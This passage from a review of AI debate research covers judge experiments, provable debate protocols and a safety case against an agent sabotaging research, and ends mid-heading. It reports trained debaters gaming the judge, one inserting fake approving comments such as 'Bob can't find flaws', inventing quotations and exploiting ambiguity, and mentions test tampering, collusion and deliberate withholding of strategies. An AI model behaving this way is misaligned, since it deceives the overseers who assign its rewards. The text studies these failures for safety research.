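They then read 24 debates that their strongest judge had got wrong. In 11 of the 12 debates about logic puzzles, the judge made a logical error, although the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the opponent's argument. The other 12 came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In six of these, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose the reading that suited it, much as debaters had exploited ambiguous words in OpenAI's physics debates. The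 researchers suspect the judge models would do better with some training in judging, because developers had tuned them to answer questions directly.

### Letting a debater choose its side

Assigning sides gives the judge an even chance of hearing a consultant defend the correct answer, which makes consultancy simple to compare with debate. But a deployed system would usually argue for its own answer, which might be right most of the time. The judge then risks rewarding the system's existing mistakes.

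Kenton and colleagues studied this with "open" versions of both methods. In open consultancy, the consultant defends its own answer, and in open debate, one debater defends its own answer while the other has to oppose it. The researchers reused earlier debates in which the assigned side matched the answer the model gave when asked directly. That answer was right for 88% of the questions with hidden articles, 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of the questions with images.

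In open consultancy, the judge found the consultant about equally convincing whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. In open debate, the judge rejected wrong answers far more often, but it also rejected some right ones.

Overall accuracy can hide this difference. Suppose, as an invented example, that 84 of 100 answers are right. A judge who accepts all 100 is 84% accurate and rewards 16 mistakes. A judge who accepts 76 of the right answers and rejects 8 of the wrong ones is also 84% accurate, but rewards only 8 mistakes. The second judge would probably be better for training, though 8 right answers would go unrewarded. The experiment produced a similar pattern. Where nothing was hidden, open debate with the strongest judge was about as accurate as open consultancy. On the questions with hidden articles, open consultancy was more accurate overall.

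### When a critic is worth hearing

Kenton and colleagues suggested that a future experiment should let both debaters choose freely which answer to defend, even if they chose the same one. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) ran such an experiment in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A proposer solves a problem and defends the solution, and a critic decides whether to agree. The judge sees the whole problem and rules on whether the solution is correct. Neither debater has to defend an answer it considers false, so both can win or both can lose. In the consultancy condition, the proposer has no critic.

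The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying right and wrong solutions. If 70 of 100 solutions are right, a judge who approves all of them is 70% accurate but scores only 41 out of 100 on macro-F1. The difference matters because consultants tend to make judges approve too many solutions.

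The table shows how much higher this score was with debate than with consultancy, and how often the judge had checked the solution itself before reaching a correct verdict.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in score (points) | Judge checked, with consultant | Judge checked, in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
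| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt, and Elasky and colleagues consider this lower figure the safer estimate.

The debater solved more problems than the judge in all five pairings, but debate helped only when the critic was clearly better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the fourth row, the critic was slightly worse at this than the judge, and in the last row it was only 0.7 points better. The judges in those two pairings also checked less once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise what the critic said instead of testing it.

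The critic lacked an advantage in the same pairings where the judge didn't check its claims, so the experiment can't show whether either problem alone would make debate fail. The three successful pairings also contained the most capable models, and five pairings are too few to rule out general ability as the explanation. A designer could still use the finding before training, by testing whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge and whether the judge checks what the critic says.

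In the successful pairings, debate helped mainly by reducing the share of wrong solutions that judges approved, which fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Judges rejected right solutions about as often as before. On the programming tasks, adding a second consultant did not close the gap, so the gain did not come merely from giving the judge more to read.

For problems where nothing is hidden from the judge, these results are more encouraging than those of 2024, but the two studies measure different things. Kenton and colleagues asked whether a judge does better with a debate than alone. Elasky and colleagues asked whether a critic helps a judge assess a solution that a stronger model has already produced, which is closer to assigning rewards in training.

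### Extra rounds have made little difference

In the successful pairings, the whole gain came from the critic's first statement. Judges who read only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate 94–99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant difference between one round and three, and Khan and colleagues found that their language model judges did best after one or two rounds. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports the same accuracy for one-turn and two-turn debates, even with trained debaters.

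This doesn't refute the theories in which long debates settle hard questions, because those theories rely on rules that narrow the dispute in each round. In these experiments the debaters could write anything and the judge read the whole transcript, so an extra round mostly gave the judge more text to assess. Judges can also stop too soon. Michael and colleagues found that in a third of the mistaken rulings on debates between people, the judge had ended the debate after one round or right after changing their mind.

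### Debaters who have not looked for the judge's weaknesses

A debater that has only been told to win hasn't learned from thousands of verdicts which tricks work on a particular judge. Khan and colleagues came closest to testing this, because the model that chose among the 16 versions of each speech also judged most of the debates. But if one speech in 1,000 contained a trick that fooled the judge, a set of 16 would include such a speech only about 1.6% of the time. In training, the first few wins would make the trick more common, and the debater could then refine it.

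Khan and colleagues also found that the language models, whose developers had trained them to be honest and helpful, often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. Choosing the most plausible wrong answers reduced this problem. A model trained only to win might lie much better. Michael and colleagues warn that their student debaters, too, may have missed strong dishonest strategies or given up too easily.

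High accuracy in these experiments therefore shows that judges can often find the truth when the liar uses the first arguments that come to mind, but not that honesty is an equilibrium. Training could help honest debaters as well, though. The honest side had failed to make good use of the evidence in the story in 46% of the mistaken rulings on debates between people, and in 67% of human judges' mistaken rulings on debates between language models.

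## Rules with proofs of correctness (2023–2026)

Since 2023, theorists have fixed in advance what each debater may do in every round and tried to prove that honesty is a winning strategy under these rules. A human judge then has to answer only a small question at the end. The 2018 proof by Irving and colleagues had a similar structure, but it needed debaters with unlimited computing power.

### Debaters who can do the work themselves

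Suppose an AI system drafts a contract of 1,024 clauses. A lawyer would have to judge each clause to be sure the contract is sound, because errors as small as a misplaced comma have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. But developers can't pay lawyers to read a whole contract for every training example.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* describes protocols that need only a small, fixed number of human judgements, however long the contract is. In the simplest one, Alice works through the clauses in order, keeps a short running record of her findings, and concludes that the contract is sound. Bob disagrees, and they repeatedly halve the disputed stretch, as in the 2018 debate about primes. After ten halvings only one clause remains, and a lawyer decides whether Alice handled it correctly.

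Bob knows which half to challenge because he has also gone through all 1,024 clauses, predicting what a lawyer would say about each. If a full check takes T steps, an honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The protocol is called "doubly efficient" because both honest debating and judging take little work.

Lawyers don't always agree, so the main theorem allows human judgement to be partly random. The honest debater then wins most debates rather than all of them, and repeating the debate makes the result more reliable. For example, if the honest debater wins two thirds of debates, it wins the majority of 15 debates about 91% of the time.

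The theorem also gives a reason for having two debaters. In classical complexity theory, a single untrusted adviser can convince a judge of the answer to any PSPACE problem. That result does not hold if part of the problem is a human judgement that can't be written as a formula and can only be obtained by asking someone. The 2023 paper shows that competition between two advisers makes efficient checking possible again.

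After training, developers would keep running the debate without people and trust Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw. This differs from the 2018 suggestion that a trained system could state its answer without debating.

The drawback is that the debaters must be able to produce the full argument. For example, a debater who writes software has to document how and why every part works. Barnes and Christiano had feared that debate could settle only questions with a proof short enough to write out, and the 2023 protocols stay roughly within that limit. The conference slides for *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* leave obfuscated arguments and biased judges to future work.

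### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how much of a debate the judge must read. They define Debate Query Complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, counting both the question and the transcript, to always reach the right verdict.

Suppose the answer comes from a circuit of 2²⁰ logic gates, which is about a million. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate that he says is wrong. The judge reads the 20 bits that identify the gate, then Alice's values for its output and its two inputs. That makes 23 bits. (The paper calls this cross-examination, although nobody questions a saved copy of a debater, as in OpenAI's rules.)

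The debaters can treat the judge's reasoning in the same way. Alice writes out every step the judge would take after reading the whole debate, and Bob points to a wrong step. The number of bits the judge reads therefore grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, for essentially every problem in PSPACE. The judge can't read far fewer, because a judge who reads 20 bits can take account of at most about a million positions, which isn't enough if the answer depends on every bit of a longer question.

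This result counts bits, which may be a poor guide to the judge's time. A person might need a week to decide whether a clinical trial was sound, though a single bit could record the answer. The proof also returns to the assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the wrong gate.

### Prover-estimator debate

In practice, Bob may know that an argument contains a flaw without being able to find it. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate, which does not require him to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, makes an argument and chooses which part to examine. Bob, the estimator, only states how likely each part is to be true.

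Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining sub-claims, such as "the claim is true if more than half of the studies support it".

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob states a probability that the answer is yes.
2. A random draw turns Bob's probability into a yes or a no. Alice receives a small payment if the result matches her answer.
3. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into sub-claims.
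4. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how likely they are to be true together.
5. A second draw, using those probabilities, makes each sub-claim true or false, and the agreed rule combines the results. Alice gains if the outcome differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
6. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the debaters repeat steps 3 to 5 for it.
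7. After the last split, Alice again says whether Bob's probability is too low or too high, and a person rules on the claim that remains.

Let k be the number of splits from the current claim down to the last one, including the current claim's own split. The last claim, on which a person rules, is at level 0. Alice's payoff at level k is

rᵏ × s × (m − p).

Here p is Bob's earlier probability for the claim. The sign s is +1 if Alice called it too low, −1 if she called it too high and 0 if she called it about right. The outcome m is 1 for yes and 0 for no. At level 0, m is the human ruling. The number r is less than 1, so the payments grow as the debate goes on, and the one based on the human ruling is the largest. If there are d levels of splitting, the payment in step 2 is rᵈ⁺¹. Bob receives the negative of Alice's total, so the game is zero-sum.

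### A worked example

Suppose the question is whether more than half of 12 studies show that a drug works. Eight of them do, so the answer is yes. There is one split, and r is 1/4, so the first payment is worth up to 1/16, the check on the split up to 1/4, and the human ruling up to 1. The table shows the average payoff for Alice, who is always honest, against three versions of Bob.

| Payment to Alice | Bob is honest | Bob says 20%, then is honest about the studies | Bob says 20% and doubts the studies too |
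|---|---|---|---|
| First payment | 0.0625 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| Check on the split | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Human ruling | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.0625 | 0.2125 | 0.2125 |

In the second column of payoffs, Bob contradicts himself. He gives the claim a 20% chance of being true, but his probabilities for the studies imply that it is certain. Alice has said that 20% is too low, so she gains a quarter of the 0.8 difference.

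In the last column, Bob keeps his claims consistent. He says there is an 80% chance that two of the eight favourable studies, chosen at random, don't show that the drug works. The majority would then hold only 20% of the time, as he first said. But this gives each favourable study only an 80% chance of showing that the drug works. Alice picks one and says 80% is too low. A person confirms that the study is favourable, and Alice gains 0.2. Either lie leaves Bob 0.15 worse off than honesty would.

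The person rules only on one study, not on who argued better or whether the drug works. The payoffs score Bob's earlier statements against that ruling. The protocol gets the evidence for the last claim from a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate, to stop her from inventing evidence to suit the path the debate took.

### Why hiding one flaw stops paying

Now suppose Alice is lying. Her argument has ten parts and holds only if all of them are true. One is false, but neither debater can tell which. Under the older rules, Bob had to choose one part to challenge, and nine times out of ten he would choose a true one.

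Under the new rules, Bob says that the conclusion is false and gives each of the ten parts a 90% chance of being true. These statements are consistent because he is certain that exactly one part is false. Alice gets nothing from the first payment or from the check on the split. If she picks a part and calls 90% too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 otherwise, which averages zero. Calling it too high also averages zero. Splitting the part into ten smaller ones doesn't help, because Bob can give each of those 99%.

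Alice would have earned at least rᵈ⁺¹ on average with an honest, suitable argument, so she does better by giving an answer she can support than one whose flaw nobody can find.

This works only if Bob knows about as much as Alice. If she knew which part was false and he didn't, she could pick it, call 90% too high and gain 0.9 by exposing the flaw in her own argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob has a strategy that avoids such losses on average and takes moderately more computation than Alice uses. He starts by treating all answers as equally likely. He then repeatedly looks for a way Alice could distinguish his probabilities from the truth and corrects them, until she can't distinguish them by more than a small margin.

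Nobody can run this procedure, because each correction requires the true answers. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists, and training would have to produce him some other way. The bound on his size also contains a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of sub-claims in each split. This factor is 64 for two sub-claims and about a billion for ten, so the guarantee is practical only for small splits.

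### Arguments that depend on every step

Bob can also defeat some honest arguments by doubting each part a little. Suppose Alice has a correct proof with 100 steps, and the payoffs are the same as in the drug example. Bob says the conclusion is certainly false but gives each step a 99% chance of being correct. These probabilities are consistent, and Alice gains only 0.01 when a person confirms a step. Bob would have lost 0.0625 to her if he had been honest, so lying is better for him.

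The same trick failed with the studies because the majority could change only if Bob cast serious doubt on each one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong whenever each sub-claim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong. This must hold however the errors are related.

If two of the eight favourable studies, chosen at random, are wrong, each has a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certainly wrong, so ρ = 4. If one of the 100 steps, chosen at random, is wrong, each has a 1% chance of being wrong and the conclusion is again certainly wrong, so ρ = 100.

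The protocol sets r to 1/ρ. A designer could choose ρ = 100 to protect the proof, but the training signal would then become very weak. An honest Alice's guaranteed payoff would fall from 1/16 to 1/10,000, and each further level of splitting would divide it by another 100.

If Alice has only unstable arguments, she may lose even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish her true unstable arguments from false ones. She needs only one stable argument for each answer, and training should encourage her to find it. The researchers suggest leaving mathematical steps to proof-checking software and using debate where the evidence is less exact, as in much of science and law.

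An error in the definition of stability undermined the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The July 2026 version corrects the definition by using each sub-claim's overall probability instead of its probability given the other sub-claims.

### What kind of equilibrium the proof provides

The theorem concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob learns the best response to it. If Alice can answer all the sub-claims in a stable argument on nearly every question, she answers nearly all the original questions correctly at any such equilibrium. In training, this means updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her.

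Alice's average payoff then indicates how well training has gone. In the drug example, she can average at most about 1/16 against a best-responding Bob. If she averages 0.05, she must be right on roughly 80% of questions. But if Bob has not learned to respond well, she can average 0.05 while being wrong much more often, so developers would need separate evidence of how well he responds.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so Bob can do well overall while failing on a particular kind of question. His best strategy may change completely when Alice changes hers.

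### Checking a sub-claim at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* replaces Bob's probabilities with random checks. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and states whether each is true. If her answers together don't imply the claim she is defending, she loses at once. Bob then works out how sensitive her conclusion is to errors. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit ρ, she loses. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, and the debate continues on that one until a person checks the last claim.

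In the drug-study example, Alice says that eight of the 12 studies are favourable. If the majority claim is false, at least two of those eight must be unfavourable, so Bob has at least a 25% chance of picking a false sub-claim at random. But if Alice claims a majority of 50 out of 99, a single mistake would overturn it, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under a limit of 4, her argument is too sensitive and she loses.

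Bob need not be equally likely to check each statement. Suppose a will is valid only if a signature is genuine and more than half of 12 witnesses support it, and Alice says that the signature is genuine and that eight witnesses support the will. Her claim fails if she is wrong about the signature or about at least two of those eight witnesses. Bob should check the signature a fifth of the time and each of the eight witnesses a tenth of the time. Whichever way the claim fails, he then has at least a one in five chance of finding an error, so ρ = 5. The protocol calculates these chances with linear programming, a standard method for finding the best allocation under fixed limits.

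The sensitivity measure, fractional block sensitivity, is the same as stability, so the new protocol handles the same kinds of argument as prover-estimator debate. Its guarantee is stronger because honesty is a dominant strategy (the best one whatever the opponent does) on each question, not just on average. The paper argues that such strategies are much easier to train, though it reports no training runs.

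The debate has to be repeated because Bob may miss an error in any single run. He has at least a 1/ρ chance of continuing to follow the error in each round, so his chance of catching it after d rounds may be as low as 1/ρᵈ.

| Sensitivity limit ρ | Rounds | Guaranteed chance of catching a false answer | Debates for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 in 16 | 72 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 in 32 | 146 |
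| 4 | 5 | 1 in 1,024 | about 4,700 |
| 10 | 5 | 1 in 100,000 | about 460,000 |

This still takes far less work than checking everything. If Alice cites 99 papers at each of five levels, the full argument ends in about 9.5 billion claims. Doubly-efficient debate could reduce the human judgements to one, but the debaters would then have to work through all 9.5 billion claims.

A second theorem in the paper shows that no protocol can do much better in general. It applies even if Bob is honest and the judge can see the entire structure of the argument, as long as the only way to learn about human judgement is to ask for it. A better protocol would need to exploit something else, such as a regular pattern in how people judge. The strongest classical proofs would require someone to "read the code" of human judgement, which is implausible according to the paper.

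The repetitions also make the judge's mistakes more serious, because the proof assumes that an honest Alice never loses. If people wrongly rejected 1% of true claims, an honest Alice would lose about 47 of 4,700 debates with ρ = 4 and five rounds, and a dishonest one might lose only about five more. Asking several people about each final claim would reduce random mistakes but take even more human time.

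### A test with small language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover-estimator debate on questions about the long QuALITY stories. Separate copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model played Alice and Bob, and larger language models stood in for the human at the end. Guan and Hou updated Bob in every iteration and Alice in every fifth, roughly as the theory recommends.

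Neither Alice nor Bob learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, Alice's average payoff was mostly negative, and her behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters didn't clearly improve either, even though the largest trained for four days, which covered 120 iterations. In a sample debate, Alice's sub-claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and Bob gave probabilities near 50% at every level.

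Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn in training, and argue that scale isn't the only problem. Their experiment can't separate these explanations. A model that can't split a claim sensibly doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, and they acknowledge that the models were small and the debates shallow. They also didn't test arguments with hidden flaws.

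They also changed the protocol's payoffs, using the Brier score to train Bob to match the larger models' rulings on sub-claims instead of having him play the zero-sum game. This gives Bob more direct help than the protocol allows, so his failure to improve suggests that estimating probabilities for sub-claims is hard for small models. It is little evidence about whether capable models would reach the equilibrium.

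### From a proof to a safety case

In a 2025 paper, Buhl and colleagues set out what else developers would need to show before relying on such a protocol. They sketch a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, and the danger is that it sabotages the work, for instance by reporting false results. The agent runs for about 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and returns something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the datacentre.

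| What the developers must show | Possible support | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training has come close to an equilibrium | Further training brings little gain | A model might avoid trying a winning strategy so that training can't reinforce it |
| At equilibrium, most answers are correct | A proof about the protocol and tests of the judges | Unstable arguments and systematic human errors |
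| The error rate stays low during use | Training continues after deployment | This works only if a few errors do little harm |
| The remaining errors can't cause a disaster | Isolation, regular resets and extra debates about the final paper | The system must not be extremely superhuman |

The proofs in this section mainly concern the second row. Buhl and colleagues compare the real debate with an impossibly large one that follows every argument to its end and asks a judge about each endpoint. A proof can show that the real debate gives nearly the same answer as the large one, but not that this answer is right, because that depends on the judges.

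They did not think anyone could yet make a strong case of this kind. They expected reliable human input to be one of the hardest parts to secure.

### What the proofs take for granted about the judge

The proofs represent human judgement as an oracle, a device that answers any question put to it. At the last step of a debate, the oracle's answer counts as the truth. If most people would misread a contract clause, the debater who agrees with the misreading is mathematically "honest". The theorems therefore guarantee the conclusion that very extensive human judgement would reach, even where that judgement is mistaken.

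The oracle's answer to a question also never depends on who is winning, how a debater words its speeches or how tired the judge is. In the noisy version, repeating a question and taking the majority answer favors the oracle's most common answer, even if it is wrong. If 70% of lawyers misread the clause, a majority of 15 independent lawyers will misread it about 95% of the time.

Asking the judge about one small claim at a time gives the debaters less room for manipulation, but Buhl and colleagues point out that a judge who sees only the last claim won't notice if a word changes its meaning between sub-claims. Prover-estimator debate has no equivalent of the cross-examination that OpenAI used against this trick.

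Buhl and colleagues suggest testing human rulings in fields such as mathematics, where researchers can check the answers. Good judgement there may not carry over to questions without a known answer. They also suggest letting debaters block claims on which people are likely to be systematically wrong.

A deeper objection is that human judgement may be unreliable when debaters have been trained hard to win. They could raise questions unlike any the judge has considered, which people answer confusedly or would need years of philosophical reflection to answer well. A model that imitates human rulings could fail on these questions too, since it learned from more ordinary cases. And once people accept a bad philosophical argument, it can be hard to talk them out of it.

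One reply is that people can often recognise the limits of a theory before they have a better one. Physicists saw signs that Newton's theory failed in extreme conditions before they had relativity or quantum mechanics. A debate could likewise end by finding that its judges can't reliably assess the question. The AI might then know answers that people can't safely use, which is tolerable only if nobody needs those answers to keep up with less cautious rivals.

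## Training debaters against a fixed judge (2023–2026)

Researchers have trained language models as debaters since 2023. The first experiments used the QuALITY stories, which only the debaters could read.

### Early experiments with hidden stories

In an update from autumn 2023, Anthropic described debates between two copies of a model based on Claude 2. Each copy wrote one argument for its assigned answer without seeing the other's. Its reward was the judge's logit for its own answer minus the logit for the other answer. Logits are the raw scores that a language model converts into probabilities, and the difference between the two equals the logarithm of the odds. If the judge is 80% sure of Alice's answer, she receives 1.4 and Bob receives −1.4. At 99% she receives 4.6, so a debater can still increase its reward by making a nearly certain judge more certain.

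The debaters became more convincing. In the main results, Anthropic trained the judge on the correct answers while training the debaters, so the judge was not fixed. Its accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, but the debaters' skill was not strongly linked to the judge's accuracy.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports the first clear gain in judge accuracy from training only the debaters. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had trained on human rulings and then left unchanged. Each debater's reward was the judge's confidence in its side, so if the judge was 80% confident in Alice's side, she received 0.8 and Bob received 0.2. The researchers also tried using logits as the reward, but the resulting debater won only 42% of its debates against the one trained on plain confidence.

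For each turn, they generated two alternative speeches, played the debate to the end from each, and trained the model towards the speech that earned the higher reward. The strength of the preference depended on the size of the difference. With their settings, if one speech left the judge 70% confident and the other left the judge 60% confident, the first was treated as better with a probability of 67% rather than 100%.

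The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with fully trained debaters than with the same models before training. Training consultants produced no such improvement. Trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story, while consultants mostly repeated quotations they had already used. The consultants' success with the original judge did not predict their success with a different judge well, which suggests that they had learned to exploit the first judge's quirks.

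Rebuttals contributed little. The judge was right 77% of the time after reading a debate and 75% of the time after reading arguments from two consultants who had never seen each other's. Most of the benefit seems to have come from reading both sides.

### Adding a critic to mathematics training

In their August 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues hid nothing from the judge. The debaters, Alice and Bob, were the same model, from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. The judge could solve about 67% of them. Alice solved slightly fewer at first but soon overtook the judge.

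The judge voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the average of these votes, r, and Bob's was 1−r. For comparison, the researchers trained Alice with the same judge but no Bob, and separately with an answer key in place of the judge. The table shows her highest accuracy on problems she had not trained on.

| What decided Alice's reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
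| The judge, without Bob | 72.6% |
| The judge, after reading Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
| The answer key | 77.3% |

The answer key shows roughly how much better Alice could have become with perfect rewards. The share of that gap that Bob's criticism closed, using the unrounded figures, is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%.

The absolute gain is only 2 percentage points. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak when Bob took part and declined when he didn't. The researchers could find each peak only because they had the answer key. Developers training a model on questions without known answers wouldn't know when to stop, so they could easily end up with a much worse model than the first row suggests.

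The comparison uses three runs without Bob, four with him and one with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but say this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

Debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of the training examples improved Alice's solutions. To find out when the debaters were still learning, the researchers matched each version of Alice and Bob against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. Both improved at first and then seemed to level off, and the win rates showed no clear cycles.

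### How to tell that a judge is being fooled

A rising reward can mean that Alice is solving more problems or that the judge is approving more mistakes. Kenton and colleagues distinguished these by comparing the judge's verdicts with the answer key, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP is the number of right answers the judge approves, and TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it approves, and FN is the number of right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

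In this invented example, Alice gives 100 answers, of which 70 are right, in each case.

| The judge | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Alice's average reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| After Alice learns to fool it | 69 of 70 | 26 of 30 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| After Bob learns to fool it | 30 of 70 | 2 of 30 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

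Alice's mathematics is equally good in all three rows. The MCC falls whichever debater exploits the judge, while the reward rises in one case and falls in the other. In the real training runs without Bob, Alice's reward went up while the MCC and her accuracy went down. With Bob, the MCC stayed stable for much longer.

### What Alice learned without an opponent

Without Bob, Alice learned to approve her own solutions in comments written as if by the judge or Bob. She did this in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

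In one problem, a boss places nine letters on a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary always types the top letter. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the task is to count the possible orders for the typing after lunch. The correct answer, 704, includes cases in which letter 9 was typed before lunch or arrives later in the afternoon. Alice got 128 because she assumed that letter 9 would always come first in the afternoon. She then added remarks such as "Bob can't find flaws", and the judge accepted her answer.

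Two simpler remedies failed. In the first, the judge compared two solutions and rewarded the one it preferred, much as OpenAI's judges had compared answers in 2020. Alice learned to exploit this judge even faster, because it favored solutions for reasons other than correctness. In the second, Alice had to write her solution as short numbered steps. Her accuracy peaked lower than with free-form solutions and then fell faster.

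Kenton and colleagues worry that such habits could spread beyond the task. A coding agent that earns rewards by altering the tests it is supposed to pass might learn more generally that the ends justify the means.

### Why Bob needed a word limit

In preliminary runs with an added opponent, Bob's criticisms grew longer and longer, and he won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards length. Alice's accuracy then collapsed. If Bob wins whatever Alice writes, r is 0 for both right and wrong answers, so her payoff does not favour the right ones.

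Bob has an advantage because he sees Alice's solution before he writes, while she must prepare for any criticism he might make. Kenton and colleagues partly welcome this, since it forces her to write a very convincing solution. After training, they would keep only Alice's first answer, so they don't mind if Bob lies as long as her answers improve. They compare him to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. But if Bob wins only because he writes at greater length, Alice has no reason to improve.

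The researchers therefore limited Bob's visible criticism to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and reduced his reward in proportion to any excess. He could still reason privately at any length. Training went similarly under all three limits. At 150 words, Bob used more bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated, though Alice's accuracy remained stable. The researchers don't report any limits above 150 words, so it is unclear how long his criticisms can be before he starts winning because of their length.

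In one debate, Alice had to find the smallest value of an expression. She found a lower bound for one quantity and assumed the quantity could reach it. Bob replied, within the 100-word limit, that no allowed numbers would produce that value. The judge checked the algebra, agreed with him and rejected her answer without finding the correct minimum.

On another problem, Alice's answer was right, but Bob claimed she had contradicted herself about sequences that begin with zero. The judge again checked the algebra and ruled for her. In both debates Bob said he had found the "single, outcome-changing error", so the judge had to do the mathematics to tell his valid objection from his false one.

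A word limit does the most harm when a mistake becomes visible only after several steps of explanation. Bob may have room to say that the mistake exists but not to show why. His sound objection then looks much like a bluff, and a judge who can't fill in the missing steps may wrongly approve Alice's answer. Kenton and colleagues suggest that stronger judges or different rules might make longer criticism safe.

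### Paying Bob to convince the judge of the truth

Bob earned a reward whenever the judge rejected Alice's answer, even if the answer was right. One version of his instructions told him to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, and another told him to give the strongest evidence against Alice. Under the first version, he often confirmed correct solutions early in training but rarely conceded later. Both versions led to the same behaviour, so the reward mattered more than the instructions.

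Kenton and colleagues then tried two payoffs that used the answer key, with a fixed model writing Alice's solutions. The first rewarded Bob for correctly judging each solution himself, which he learned to do well. The second rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, which meant defending right answers and refuting wrong ones, and he improved only slowly.

Bob could therefore learn to recognise a wrong answer, but struggled to convince the judge that it was wrong. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge may have changed its first assessment too rarely. They did not test which explanation is right.

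This difficulty fits the finding of Elasky and colleagues, who did not train debaters, that debate helped only where the judge checked the critic's claims. They also point out that the judge's two kinds of error affect training differently. Approving a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

### A weaker judge and dishonest instructions

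Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals had almost no benefit but left open whether they might help during training. Kenton and colleagues found that whether they help during training depends on the judge. With the normal judge, letting Alice answer Bob's criticism made no difference. They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its ruling to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge's verdicts stayed most accurate when Alice could reply, less accurate with Bob's criticism alone, and least accurate without Bob. When she could reply, Alice became nearly as accurate as she had been with the normal judge and no reply.

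The debates got worse even though the verdicts improved. Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question, and Alice responded with accusations and capital letters. Kenton and colleagues call the better verdicts a tentative point in favour of longer debates, but say they had hoped the debaters would behave differently.

They also instructed Alice to give a convincing wrong answer. At first she obeyed, though she sometimes mentioned that she was supposed to be wrong. During training she gradually learned to ignore the instruction, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a deliberate mistake. Her accuracy peaked at about the same level as usual.

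Telling Bob to mislead the weakened judge had a more lasting effect. Bob continued to invent errors and the judge kept accepting them, but Alice's accuracy improved about as much as before. Kenton and colleagues consider such instructions a mild test and have not tried models that learned to deceive during earlier training. They also warn that systems already pursuing another goal could collude instead of trying to win.

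### When critics learn spurious objections

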